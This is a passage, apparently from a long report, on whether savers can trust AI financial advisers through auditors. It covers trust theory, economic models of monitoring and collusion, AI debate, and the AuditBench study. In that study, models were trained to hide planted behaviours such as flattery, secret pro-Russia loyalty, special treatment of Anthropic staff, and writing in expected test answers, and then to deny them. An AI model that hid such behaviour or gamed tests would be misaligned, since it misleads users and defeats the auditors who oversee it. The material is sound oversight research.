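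Anderson concedes that many Americans don't use the abilities she describes. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with one's values. Levy thinks there is a more basic problem. He accepts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria identify real signs of expertise, but argues that it takes expertise to settle a live dispute with them. To know whether agreement among scientists is suspiciously close, for example, one must know how far scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Both sides of a dispute may have people with excellent credentials, and each may accuse the other of a financial motive. Asking other experts whom to trust leads back to the regress, because one must then decide which of those experts to trust.

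Levy argues that people use such signs to extend trust they already have. A regulator's approval will therefore lead a saver to trust an auditor only if she already trusts the regulator. His argument is most persuasive where a well-funded party works hard to look credible, as the tobacco industry did when it paid for research to cultivate friendly scientists. A large AI company could cultivate auditors in the same way. The argument is weaker for simple questions, such as whether the company can dismiss the auditor, though even then the saver relies on someone to report the terms truthfully.

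Levy would rather make the signs of trustworthiness more reliable than train people to read them. He notes that when trade outgrew personal acquaintance, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's reputation, and came to rely on trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules instead. For AI advice, that would mean making sure that the auditors who look trustworthy to a saver usually are.

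### Whether an auditor is easier to judge than the adviser

The regress is a problem only if each new overseer is as hard to judge as the last. An auditor may be much easier to judge than an AI adviser, depending on what the auditor does and whom it answers to.

An AI adviser gives opinions on pensions, illness and marriage, but its auditor may only have to answer a narrower question, such as whether the adviser favours one fund provider. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, treats knowing who the experts are as expertise in a very specific domain, and the same could be true of knowing whether a chatbot has a particular bias. The evidence can also be simple. A statistics student can check a count of recommendations, even though nobody can follow the whole computation behind any one of them. If the auditor publishes its questions and counts, others can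 repeat the work, and savers no longer have to trust a single firm.

Interpretability research helps less, because only a few specialists can assess a claim about patterns inside a model. If the question is narrow, the saver may also take "no bias towards this provider" to mean "good advice".

An auditor can build up a track record over many years and many models, while each new version of the adviser starts without one. The auditor may also face legal liability. If a law let savers recover losses caused by a false report, or let a regulator withdraw the auditor's licence, a saver would know that the auditor had a reason to be careful, whatever she thought of its methods. But liability might also lead auditors to promise very little and hedge their reports so heavily that nobody could sue over them.

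*Replaceability* also matters. An auditor can be replaced without anyone giving up the adviser, so a poor auditor is easy to drop. But if the company holds the power to replace the auditor, it can drop a strict one and hire a lenient one. That power protects savers when a regulator or a consumer group holds it.

The objection that an intermediary only shifts dependence from the adviser to itself is therefore right about an auditor that works in secret, under a contract with the company, and vouches for the adviser in general terms. It is much weaker against an auditor that tests a stated claim, publishes its results and can lose its position if they are wrong. A rival AI falls between the two, because the saver can ask it a narrow question and quickly replace it, but can't sue it or have its licence revoked.

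### Responsibility for a system nobody fully understands

Liability also affects what kind of trust is possible. Inkeri Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) starts from a common philosophical distinction between trust and reliance. A climber relies on a rope and may be disappointed if it breaks, but only a person can betray her. Koskinen defends the view that science needs trust as well as reliance, because researchers constantly use work they can't check. When they use an instrument they don't understand, they trust its builders, who understand it and can answer for it.

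In her view, AI breaks this arrangement because its computations are too fast and complex for any person to grasp fully. Even the developers don't completely understand them, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility. She describes researchers who printed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image-recognition systems label almost any scene as a toaster. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked so well.

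Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on opaque computer simulations if testing, past performance and expert knowledge show that the results are reliable. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it doesn't address who is responsible. Other philosophers reject her starting point. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, holds that people can trust objects, in the sense of no longer questioning them. Koskinen answers that a responsible scientist needs good reasons before she stops questioning an instrument, and that those reasons normally include trust in its makers.

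Her argument concerns science, but it helps show what an auditor can add for the saver. The auditor can answer for having run the tests it describes, reported the unwelcome results and disclosed who paid, even though it doesn't understand the adviser well enough to answer for everything that happens inside it. If it lied about the tests, the results or the funding, it would betray the saver, whereas a rival AI that overlooked the adviser's bias would only let her down.

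A human auditor therefore lets the person being advised replace part of her dependence on the AI with trust in someone who can be blamed. She still has to rely on the AI itself for sound advice, even if it passes the tests. Koskinen's demand for full understanding may be too strict, since drug companies can be liable for harm from medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. An AI company could be liable for its adviser on the same basis.

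### Following another's judgement for one's own reasons

Hardwig, Goldman and Anderson mostly discuss what to believe. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. His "normal justification thesis" holds that a person should follow an authority if she would comply better with those reasons by following it than by relying on her own judgement. She then lets its directive replace her own weighing of the matter. Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself.

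If a regulator barred the adviser from promoting the more expensive fund, obeying the regulator would serve the saver's own aim of a secure old age. The theory fits an auditor less well, because an auditor gives information and rarely gives orders, but the reasoning is similar if the saver decides to act on the auditor's warnings without checking the evidence. The second condition limits this deference, so she might let others settle which index fund is cheapest, but not whether she should retire early to look after a parent.

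Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts Raz with Robert Wolff, who claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. For Wolff, an autonomous person has to make up her own mind about what to do. A defender of Raz can reply that she does this when she works out whom to follow and on which subjects. But that reply assumes she can recognise a good authority, which raises Goldman's problem again. An auditor could pass Raz's test without the saver being able to tell.

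Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of political legitimacy. *The Limits of Razian Authority* explains his objection that the thesis can't deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator, much like the wise dictator in Lazar's argument about explanation. It treats this as a more serious objection than Kenneth Himma's, which is that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may decide. A brilliant auditor that nobody could question or remove might serve the saver's interests perfectly, but she would have no say in how it did so.

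### What a person can keep without understanding

Even if the saver never understands the adviser, she can keep some control over who examines it, what they examine and which aims the advice should serve. She could keep one of these kinds of control and lose the others.

**Choosing and dismissing the intermediary.** A saver can't dismiss a regulator by herself, but she can vote, complain or join a consumer group that hires its own auditor. To do any of this sensibly, she has to notice when something has gone wrong. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that AI systems make this unusually hard. Radiologists can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during a scan, and they pause it because they know the image will be inaccurate. AI systems mostly give no such warning, so users can't tell when to stop relying on them. An intermediary could supply the warning.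 A notice that an adviser is unreliable on choices between index funds would help the saver more than a general seal of approval.

Buijsman and colleagues worry that AI support can wear away *domain-specific autonomy*, the ability to govern oneself within one area of skill. In research they review, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and were less able to work without it. Students who had used an AI tool to comment on each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once they lost access to it. The first result is self-reported, and the second study did not look at long-term effects, so neither proves lasting damage.

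Auditors who had worked mainly with audit support software were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. If the people who audit AI advisers leave most of the testing to other AI systems, they may likewise lose the skill that made them worth consulting. Marchal and colleagues at Google see a related danger that human critical review of AI agents will become obsolete.

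Buijsman and colleagues don't think every loss of skill matters. A programmer who writes worse code alone but better code with AI may have lost nothing important. Similarly, the saver can do without knowing how to calculate compound interest, but it is riskier for her to forget that charges matter, because then she wouldn't know when to look for another adviser or auditor.

An auditor might examine whether the adviser breaks the law, favours a provider or leaves savers with less money. A saver might care more about avoiding weapons manufacturers or leaving something to her children, and she needs no technical knowledge to say so. Anderson similarly argues that scientific researchers have no special expertise in value judgements, and that ordinary people may criticise a theory for leaving out values that matter.

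If the company alone chooses the auditor's question, the auditor can answer it honestly and still miss what a user cares about. A panel of users could choose some of the questions instead, though that user's concern might not be among them. The user can ask a rival AI any question, but it may not be able to answer.

**Endorsing one's own aims.** Buijsman and colleagues argue that working towards a goal with an AI system can bias how people form their values in that area, without their noticing. An adviser might therefore influence which aims the saver endorses, even though nobody else can endorse them on her behalf. Suppose she once wanted to stop work at 60 and help with her grandchildren. Her adviser talks about retirement almost entirely in terms of the final balance, and after two years she thinks mainly about the balance and plans to work until 68. An auditor who checked whether the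 advice matched users' stated aims would find a closer match than before, because her aims had moved towards the advice.

The evidence for changes this deep is thinner than the evidence for loss of skill. Marchal and colleagues cite studies in which language models affected people's political beliefs and choice of words, but these are much smaller changes than a change in what someone wants from life. They also expect future systems to anticipate users' needs before users have put them into words. That would be convenient, but it would give the saver fewer occasions to work out for herself what she wants.

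Buijsman and colleagues suggest adding friction that makes people pause over a choice. The saver could, for example, write down what she wants from retirement before she consults the adviser, and read it again a year later. With users' permission, an auditor could compare thousands of these notes and report whether people's aims were drifting in the same direction. The saver would still have to decide whether she had changed her mind for reasons she accepts.

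## Formal models of auditors, certifiers and competing advisers

A saver who can't judge an auditor's methods can still work out how much its approval should reassure her if someone tells her how often such audits go wrong. This simple calculation doesn't explain why an auditor would do the work, publish its findings or resist a bribe. Economists have built models of each of these problems, and computer scientists have built models of two AI systems arguing in front of a human judge. The results all depend on the models' assumptions, some of which fit AI advisers badly.

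### How much a clean report should reassure anyone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of AI advisers have a hidden bias towards some provider. An auditor detects half of the biased advisers and wrongly flags 5% of the unbiased ones.

Out of 1,000 advisers, 100 have a lean and 900 are sound. The auditor catches 50 of the 100 and passes the other 50. It flags 45 of the 900 and passes 855. It therefore issues 905 clean reports, which state that it found no fault, and 50 of them go to advisers with a lean:

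50 ÷ (50 + 855) = 5.5%

The clean report has nearly halved the risk, but about one in eighteen of the advisers that passed still has a lean.

A second auditor with the same error rates then tests those 905 advisers independently. It catches 25 of the remaining 50 and wrongly flags about 43 of the 855, which leaves 25 advisers with a lean and 812 without. The risk falls to 25 ÷ 837, or 3.0%. Getting the risk below 1% would take four independent clean reports in total.

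If the second auditor errs in the same cases as the first, perhaps because both use the same test questions, it passes the same 905 advisers and the risk stays at 5.5%. Adding ten more auditors of this kind would not lower it. In an intermediate case, where the second auditor catches only one in five of the leans that the first one missed, the risk falls to 4.7%.

Finally, suppose a single auditor tests as accurately as before but suppresses 80% of its adverse findings and issues clean reports instead. Its tests produce 95 adverse findings, 50 right and 45 wrong. It hides 40 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones, so 90 advisers with a lean and 891 sound ones get clean reports.

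| What the saver sees | Advisers with a lean that pass | Sound advisers that pass | Risk of a lean after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One clean report | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Two, from independent auditors | 25 | 812 | 3.0% |
| Two, from auditors with identical errors | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| One, from an auditor that hides 80% of adverse findings | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |

The same rule produces every row:

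odds of a lean after a clean report = odds before × (share of leaning advisers that pass ÷ share of sound advisers that pass)

With one honest audit, the odds are 1/9 × 0.50/0.95, which is a probability of about 5.5%. Suppression raises the second fraction to 0.90/0.99, which is so close to 1 that the report barely changes the odds. A saver who doesn't know about the suppression will still put the probability at 5.5%.

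Only 50 of the auditor's 95 adverse findings are right, so an adverse finding is a reason to test again before punishing anyone. If the auditor suppresses some adverse findings, 10 of the 19 it still publishes are right. That is the same proportion as before, so suppression makes published adverse findings rarer but no less reliable.

The detection rate matters most here and is the hardest figure to determine, because researchers can measure it only on faults they already know about.

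### When nobody needs to watch the monitor

An auditor can save money by skipping tests that nobody sees, and anyone hired to check the auditor could skip work in the same way. In *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, Diamond (1984) worked out when a monitor will do its job unwatched, using the case of banks, which check borrowers on behalf of depositors.

A simplified version, *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996), gives a numerical example. A business needs $1 million for a project that has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise returns $1 million. Only the owner sees the result. The business borrows $100 from each of 10,000 people, and none of them checks the result because that would cost each of them $200. The owner could then claim a bad result and keep the difference. The lenders can only protect themselves with a contract that closes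 the business whenever it pays less than a fixed sum. The contract makes the owner pay when he can, but it also destroys a $1 million business in the 20% of cases where the result really was bad. To earn 5% on average, the lenders have to charge 31.25%.

Suppose a banker borrows from the 10,000 people, lends to the business and checks it once for everyone. If the project has done badly, the banker can see that, accept $1 million and leave the business open. The depositors can't see whether the banker checks, so they impose the same harsh contract on the bank: it must pay in full or close. With a single loan, adding the banker achieves nothing, because the bank falls short whenever the borrower does.

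If a bank makes two loans whose results are independent, a good one can cover a bad one. The bank then fails only when both go bad, which happens 4% of the time (20% × 20%). Depositors accept a promised rate of 9.375%, and borrowers pay 18.875% instead of 31.25%. The banker has a reason to check the loans, because checking saves the bank when just one goes bad, but only if the banker earns a profit that failure would wipe out. Diamond calls this profit a control rent. As the number of independent loans grows, the risk of failure and this rent both shrink towards zero. Depositors never look at the loans and notice only whether they get their money.

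An AI auditor could face a similar contract if it had to guarantee its clean reports and lost its licence when too many of the advisers it had passed turned out to have a lean. If the auditor had only one client, the penalty would often be the result of bad luck. But if it had 200 clients, 20 of them with a lean, it would miss about ten if it ran its tests, with less than a 1% chance of missing more than 15, and all 20 if it ran none. A regulator could therefore revoke the licence of any auditor that missed more than 15, without having to observe the tests.

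AI advice breaks two of the assumptions behind this. Depositors know at once when a bank hasn't paid them, but a saver may never learn that her adviser was biased, so somebody would have to discover the auditor's misses later. The misses also may not be independent. Diamond admits that real borrowers tend to default together. If most of the 200 advisers run on a few companies' models, a bias that gets past the auditor's tests once may get past them every time. A diligent auditor could then miss all 20 and look like an idle one.

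### How little a certifier may reveal

Even a diligent auditor may publish very little. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies certifiers who learn what sellers know about their own products and then choose what to tell buyers. It shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

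An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the values of different AI advisers to a user are spread evenly between $0 and $100 a year. Each company knows what its own adviser is worth, but users don't. They assume that an adviser without a certificate is worthless, since a company with a good one would have had it certified.

If the certifier publishes exact scores, a company whose adviser is worth $30 will pay at most $30 for a certificate. The most profitable single fee is $50, which half the companies pay, so the certifier earns an average of $25 per adviser. If it instead gives an identical certificate to everyone who pays, users value each certified adviser at the average, $50. Every company can then charge $50 with a certificate and nothing without one, so even the company with the worst adviser will pay almost $50, and the certifier nearly doubles its income while telling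 users nothing. If some advisers were harmful, the certifier would refuse to certify them because they would lower the average, and a certificate would then show that an adviser had met a minimal standard.

Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. A company whose adviser is worth $90 loses by selling it as average, so a competing certifier can win its business by publishing the true score.

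Having several AI auditors may do little for savers if the AI companies choose their own auditors and tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. In their model, an authority acting for everyone could do better by raising the standard for a pass.

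Nobody needs to bribe a certifier for a certificate that reveals nothing. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that such a certificate doesn't work when quality depends on the producer's effort, because it gives producers no reason to improve. The certifier then has to reveal something, which makes a good result worth a bribe. Under some conditions, a deliberately imprecise report keeps the certifier honest and leads producers to invest more than they would under full disclosure. The quality of AI advice also depends on effort, because a company can usually reduce a lean in the advice if it spends enough on finding and correcting it.

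In Lizzeri's model, sellers know their own quality, but an AI company may not know the quality of its adviser. If the company has never tallied what its adviser recommends, it isn't hiding a known bias when it declines an audit, so users can infer little from the missing certificate. An auditor would have to find out something nobody knew, and the company might prefer not to know it. The model also assumes that users know exactly what a certificate means and value it correctly. A saver who mistakes a bare pass for a high score would do worse than any buyer in the model.

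### The price of an auditor's silence

Lizzeri's certifier tells the truth, though it reveals little, whereas the supervisor in Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion might lie. Tirole first set out the model in the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). A principal sends a supervisor to get information about an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can hide but not invent. If the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent will pay to keep it hidden. To get an honest report, the principal has to offer the supervisor at least as much as the agent would pay for silence. Tirole concludes that such collusion can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and communication within an organisation.

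In the retirement example, if a million savers consulted the adviser, the lean would bring the favoured fund an extra $10 billion, on which it would charge $20 million a year. If the fund provider passed half of this charge to the AI company, the company would gain by paying an auditor anything up to $10 million a year to say nothing. A regulator that wanted the truth would have to offer the auditor more.

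The regulator can pay the auditor less if a bribe is worth less to the auditor than it costs the company. The company can't openly pay for silence, so it might offer consulting work or next year's audit. If the auditor values each $2 of such favours at only $1, a reward of just over $5 million is enough. Banning auditors from consulting for their clients, or letting someone other than the company appoint them, reduces the reward needed to keep them honest.

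An auditor can also agree not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They showed that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. Counting an adviser's recommendations meets both conditions fairly well, but months of research on an AI's internal workings do not. An AI company also doesn't need to bribe the auditor if it can write a contract that keeps the auditor from asking awkward questions.

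Tirole's assumption that supervisors can't invent evidence is doubtful in AI auditing. Many findings about AI advisers are statistical, and nearly half of the flags in the worked calculation were wrong. A reward of millions per finding would tempt an auditor to keep running tests until something turned up by chance, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests before paying. Tirole also assumes that the principal writes the supervisor's contract. In AI auditing, the audited company often writes it. Researchers changed the same arrangement for pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

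### When opponents inform an unsophisticated listener

A company may find it harder to silence everyone who gains from exposing it than to buy off one auditor. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that people with competing interests will reveal all the relevant facts. In their model, parties can stay silent but can't make false statements, because the listener can verify what they say.

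A sophisticated listener may not need competition. Suppose a fund's charge could be anything from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a saver assumes it is 0.5% whenever the provider won't tell her. Any provider that charges less than 0.5% then gains by showing her its charge, and only those that charge 0.5% stay silent. She can therefore learn the charge from a single self-interested provider, but she has to know that charges exist and matter, and what the provider wants.

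An unsophisticated listener believes what she sees and doesn't ask what is missing. Competition between advisers doesn't always help her. Suppose provider A pays one adviser and provider B pays another. The first shows her that A is cheaper than B, and the second shows her that B has better service than A. Provider C is cheaper than both, but neither adviser gains by mentioning it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for a lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, meaning that whenever the listener is about to choose badly, someone who knows better would profit from showing her a better choice. In this example, an adviser paid by C would have that incentive.

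A rival AI often fails this condition. The maker of one general-purpose chatbot gains little when a saver rejects another chatbot's choice of fund, so the two systems are not really opponents. If both favour the same fund, neither will point out a better one. Chatbots can also make false statements. The saver can check a claim about charges against the fund's documents, but not a claim that the fund "suits long-term investors". A rival AI would come closer to the model if it were trained to find faults in the adviser's answers, rewarded for doing so, and limited to evidence the saver can check.

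How much a saver learns from a rival also depends on what the rival knows about her. *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* models buyers who go from seller to seller for product information and recommendations. If sellers can see what buyers already believe, or can coordinate, buyers may learn only as much as a monopolist would tell them. If buyers keep their beliefs private and searching takes almost no effort, they can get full information. A saver who pastes the adviser's answer into a rival AI reveals what she has been told. She could ask the rival without showing it the answer, but then it couldn't criticise that answer.

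According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, adding advisers can leave the listener knowing less when disclosing verifiable information takes effort or money, because each adviser may disclose less if others might do it instead. Documenting an AI adviser's bias properly takes work, so several auditors who could each do it may all leave it to one another.

### Debate between two AI systems

Milgrom and Roberts's listener can understand the evidence once she sees it, but AI debate is proposed for questions that are too hard for the person judging the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a 2019 follow-up, describes debate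 as a way to safely get advice from highly capable AI systems.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday, where Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller follows this one line of argument until it reaches a point she can judge, without ever seeing a full comparison of the two places. A debater who changes the subject loses.

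They also show how a judge who can add up and check a single case can settle a claim about an enormous number of cases. Their example is counting prime numbers, but the method works for the lean in retirement advice. Suppose the adviser recommended the favoured fund in 300 of 1,000 conversations, and Alice falsely says 200:

1. Alice splits the conversations into two halves and gives a count for each, say 100 and 100. The counts have to add up to 200, so at least one of them is false.
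2. Bob, who has read all the conversations, points to a half where her count is false.
3. Alice splits that half and gives two new counts, and Bob again picks a false one.
4. After at most ten splits, one conversation is left. The saver reads it and sees whether Alice has described it correctly.

A million conversations would take only 20 splits. The saver does almost no work, but she needs the real records. Irving and colleagues stress that debate fails if debaters can falsify what they reveal to the judge.

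The general version of this argument is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. Let H be a judge with limited time. Questions that H can answer alone belong to a class called P. If an AI may supply a proof for H to check, as one might check a finished sudoku, the class grows to NP. With two debaters, Alice wins a question q if

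there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of exchanges can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole transcript. For any problem debate can decide this way, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

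Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a mistake. In their small experiment, a program given only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels. The dishonest debater had to commit to its false answer in advance, and no people took part.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

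Without unlimited computing power, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. Suppose a large number is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Both she and Bob, the honest debater, can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false. Alice then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. To show which range does, Bob would have to find a factor, and widely used encryption relies on how difficult that is. He can only guess which range to challenge, and Alice can then divide that range in the same way.

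One remedy, called doubly-efficient debate, makes debaters write out the complete argument so that no gap remains. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that the debaters' work then stays manageable, and the judge has to check only a small part of the argument. But the main attraction of debate was that the two sides could go straight to the disputed point, and they lose this when they have to write out everything.

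In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, but she earns it only if she got the direction right.

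This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice makes ten claims and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice disputes is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns very little. To beat him, she would have to know which claim was false, and then her argument would no longer be obfuscated.

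Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this game, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can, on average, hold off a dishonest prover with comparable computation. The estimator's work rises very steeply with the number of claims per step, so Alice can make only a few at a time. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined a suitable argument. Three of the paper's present authors found and corrected the error.

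### Fragile arguments and fallible judges

A suitable argument survives small errors in its parts. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support it when no more than half do, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed. Bob can pick one of her listed papers at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing her. With ten picks, she would escape at most about 6% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false entry would overturn the result, so Bob would have to check all 50.

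In their version of debate, Bob can either pick a claim to examine or show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses. This gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate for the same class of problems. It works on every individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. It also saves a great deal of work. If Alice supports each claim with 99 others, three levels deep, the bottom level has about 970,000 claims. As long as every step is as robust as the two-thirds example, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each round, so 300 rounds would almost certainly expose her. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

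An honest Alice loses if her only arguments are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their method can't distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. They hope fragile arguments will mostly turn out to be mathematical, so that a computer can check them separately. In financial advice, only some fragile arguments can be checked separately. The case for a cheaper fund that tracks the same market depends on one or two facts, which the saver can look up. But advice to retire at 60 combines guesses about returns, health and spending, and small changes in several of them could reverse it. Such advice might lose the debate even if it was sound, which would be safe but not very helpful.

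The theory also needs a capable enough judge, and Irving and colleagues don't assume that people are good enough. They worry that people accept arguments for what they already believe, and that some good arguments depend on ideas the judge can't understand. They suggest remedies such as using several judges or giving better instructions, and think the question should be tested by experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such test, with more hopeful results for human judges than for AI ones. Proofs about the best strategy also don't show that an AI system will learn it, so *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the subject.

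In practice, the saver may never see a debate, because Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, and a trained adviser can answer without one. The AI company would choose the questions, the judges and their instructions, and both debaters might be copies of its own model. If the company told her that debate had made its adviser honest, she would need an auditor to find out whether the training had happened as described.

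## Experiments on whether auditors can find hidden influence

The worked calculation about clean reports used an invented detection rate, in which the auditor caught half of the biased advisers. To measure a real rate, researchers train a model to behave in a particular way and not to admit it, then test whether an auditor who hasn't been told what the behavior is can identify it.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

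In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which they trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some copies flatter their users, some try to make users emotionally attached, and some agree with users who are wrong. Others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. One group gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

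Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. The team taught half of the models by example, with 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. At first, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those taught by example on about 9%. The team then trained the models to stop confessing. A milder method gave them answers to copy that did not confess, and a stricter one also marked their earlier confessions as mistakes. After the stricter training, confession rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively.

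The auditor was also an AI system, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target model and change the target's instructions. The team compared 13 sets of tools, one of which was conversation alone. After writing 25,000 tokens, or very roughly 19,000 words, the auditor had to give at most ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another AI model judged at least one guess to be right. The team ran 16 audits for each target model and set of tools, or 11,648 in all.

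### What the investigator found and missed

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone, according to the paper, or about 37% according to the team's March 2026 summary. The best tools raised the success rate above 50%.

| What the investigator had besides conversation | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A helper that makes the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
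| A helper that makes the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

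The three best tools all get the target to answer in ways it usually doesn't, since its training not to confess has the most effect on its usual way of answering. The helper is a second AI model that writes a wide range of prompts and collects the results.

Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion were easy to find because they appear in nearly every response. Agreeing with users who are wrong was harder to find, and the investigator detected it in only 17 of 64 audits when using conversation alone. The investigator often completely missed the secret loyalty to Russia and the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, because they appear only with particular topics or users.

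One of the helpers did solve the case of the Anthropic researchers. It made the target write messages as a user, and the target wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as such a person, saw the praise, and compared it with the answers other users got. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

The retirement adviser's bias towards the provider is much more like the secret loyalty than the flattery, because it appears only when the conversation turns to funds. If the bias appeared only with users who knew little about finance, an auditor would also have to think of posing as such a user. This is a realistic worry, since GPT-5.2's recommendations varied with the user's financial literacy.

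Success rates also differed widely between models. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of models that had learned by example and had the stricter training, and for these models no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind is closer to future commercial models. A commercial adviser might learn to prefer famous fund companies from texts about those companies rather than texts about its own habits, so it may have no description of its bias for an auditor to draw out.

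### Why good evidence led to wrong conclusions

Some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour but still didn't help the investigator, often because it barely used them. In two-thirds of the audits where it could make the target continue raw text, it never did. The helpers made such a difference because they did the work without being asked.

Other tools misled the investigator. The change meant to make the target more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the investigator then looked for. With Petri's summaries, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 audits of models that agree with mistaken users, up from 17. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 when it could only talk to the target. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, and the investigator asked the target about a third as many questions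 of its own when it had the summaries.

Investigators sometimes failed to identify a planted behaviour even when they had a direct clue. One such behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that examined the model's internal activity picked up patterns related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was close to the truth, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

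Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. This favours auditors who start with a narrow question. Someone who already suspects the adviser of favouring one of five fund providers can ask for a recommendation 1,000 times and count how often it picks each provider. Someone who knows only that the adviser may have a fault has to consider flattery, politics, animal welfare and many other possibilities, and may never test its advice on index funds.

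### What planted behaviours can show about a real adviser

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an audit should find, which they don't when auditing ChatGPT. They can also repeat the test with an AI investigator, which can start afresh 16 times. In an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but people can't audit the same model again once they know what was wrong with it.

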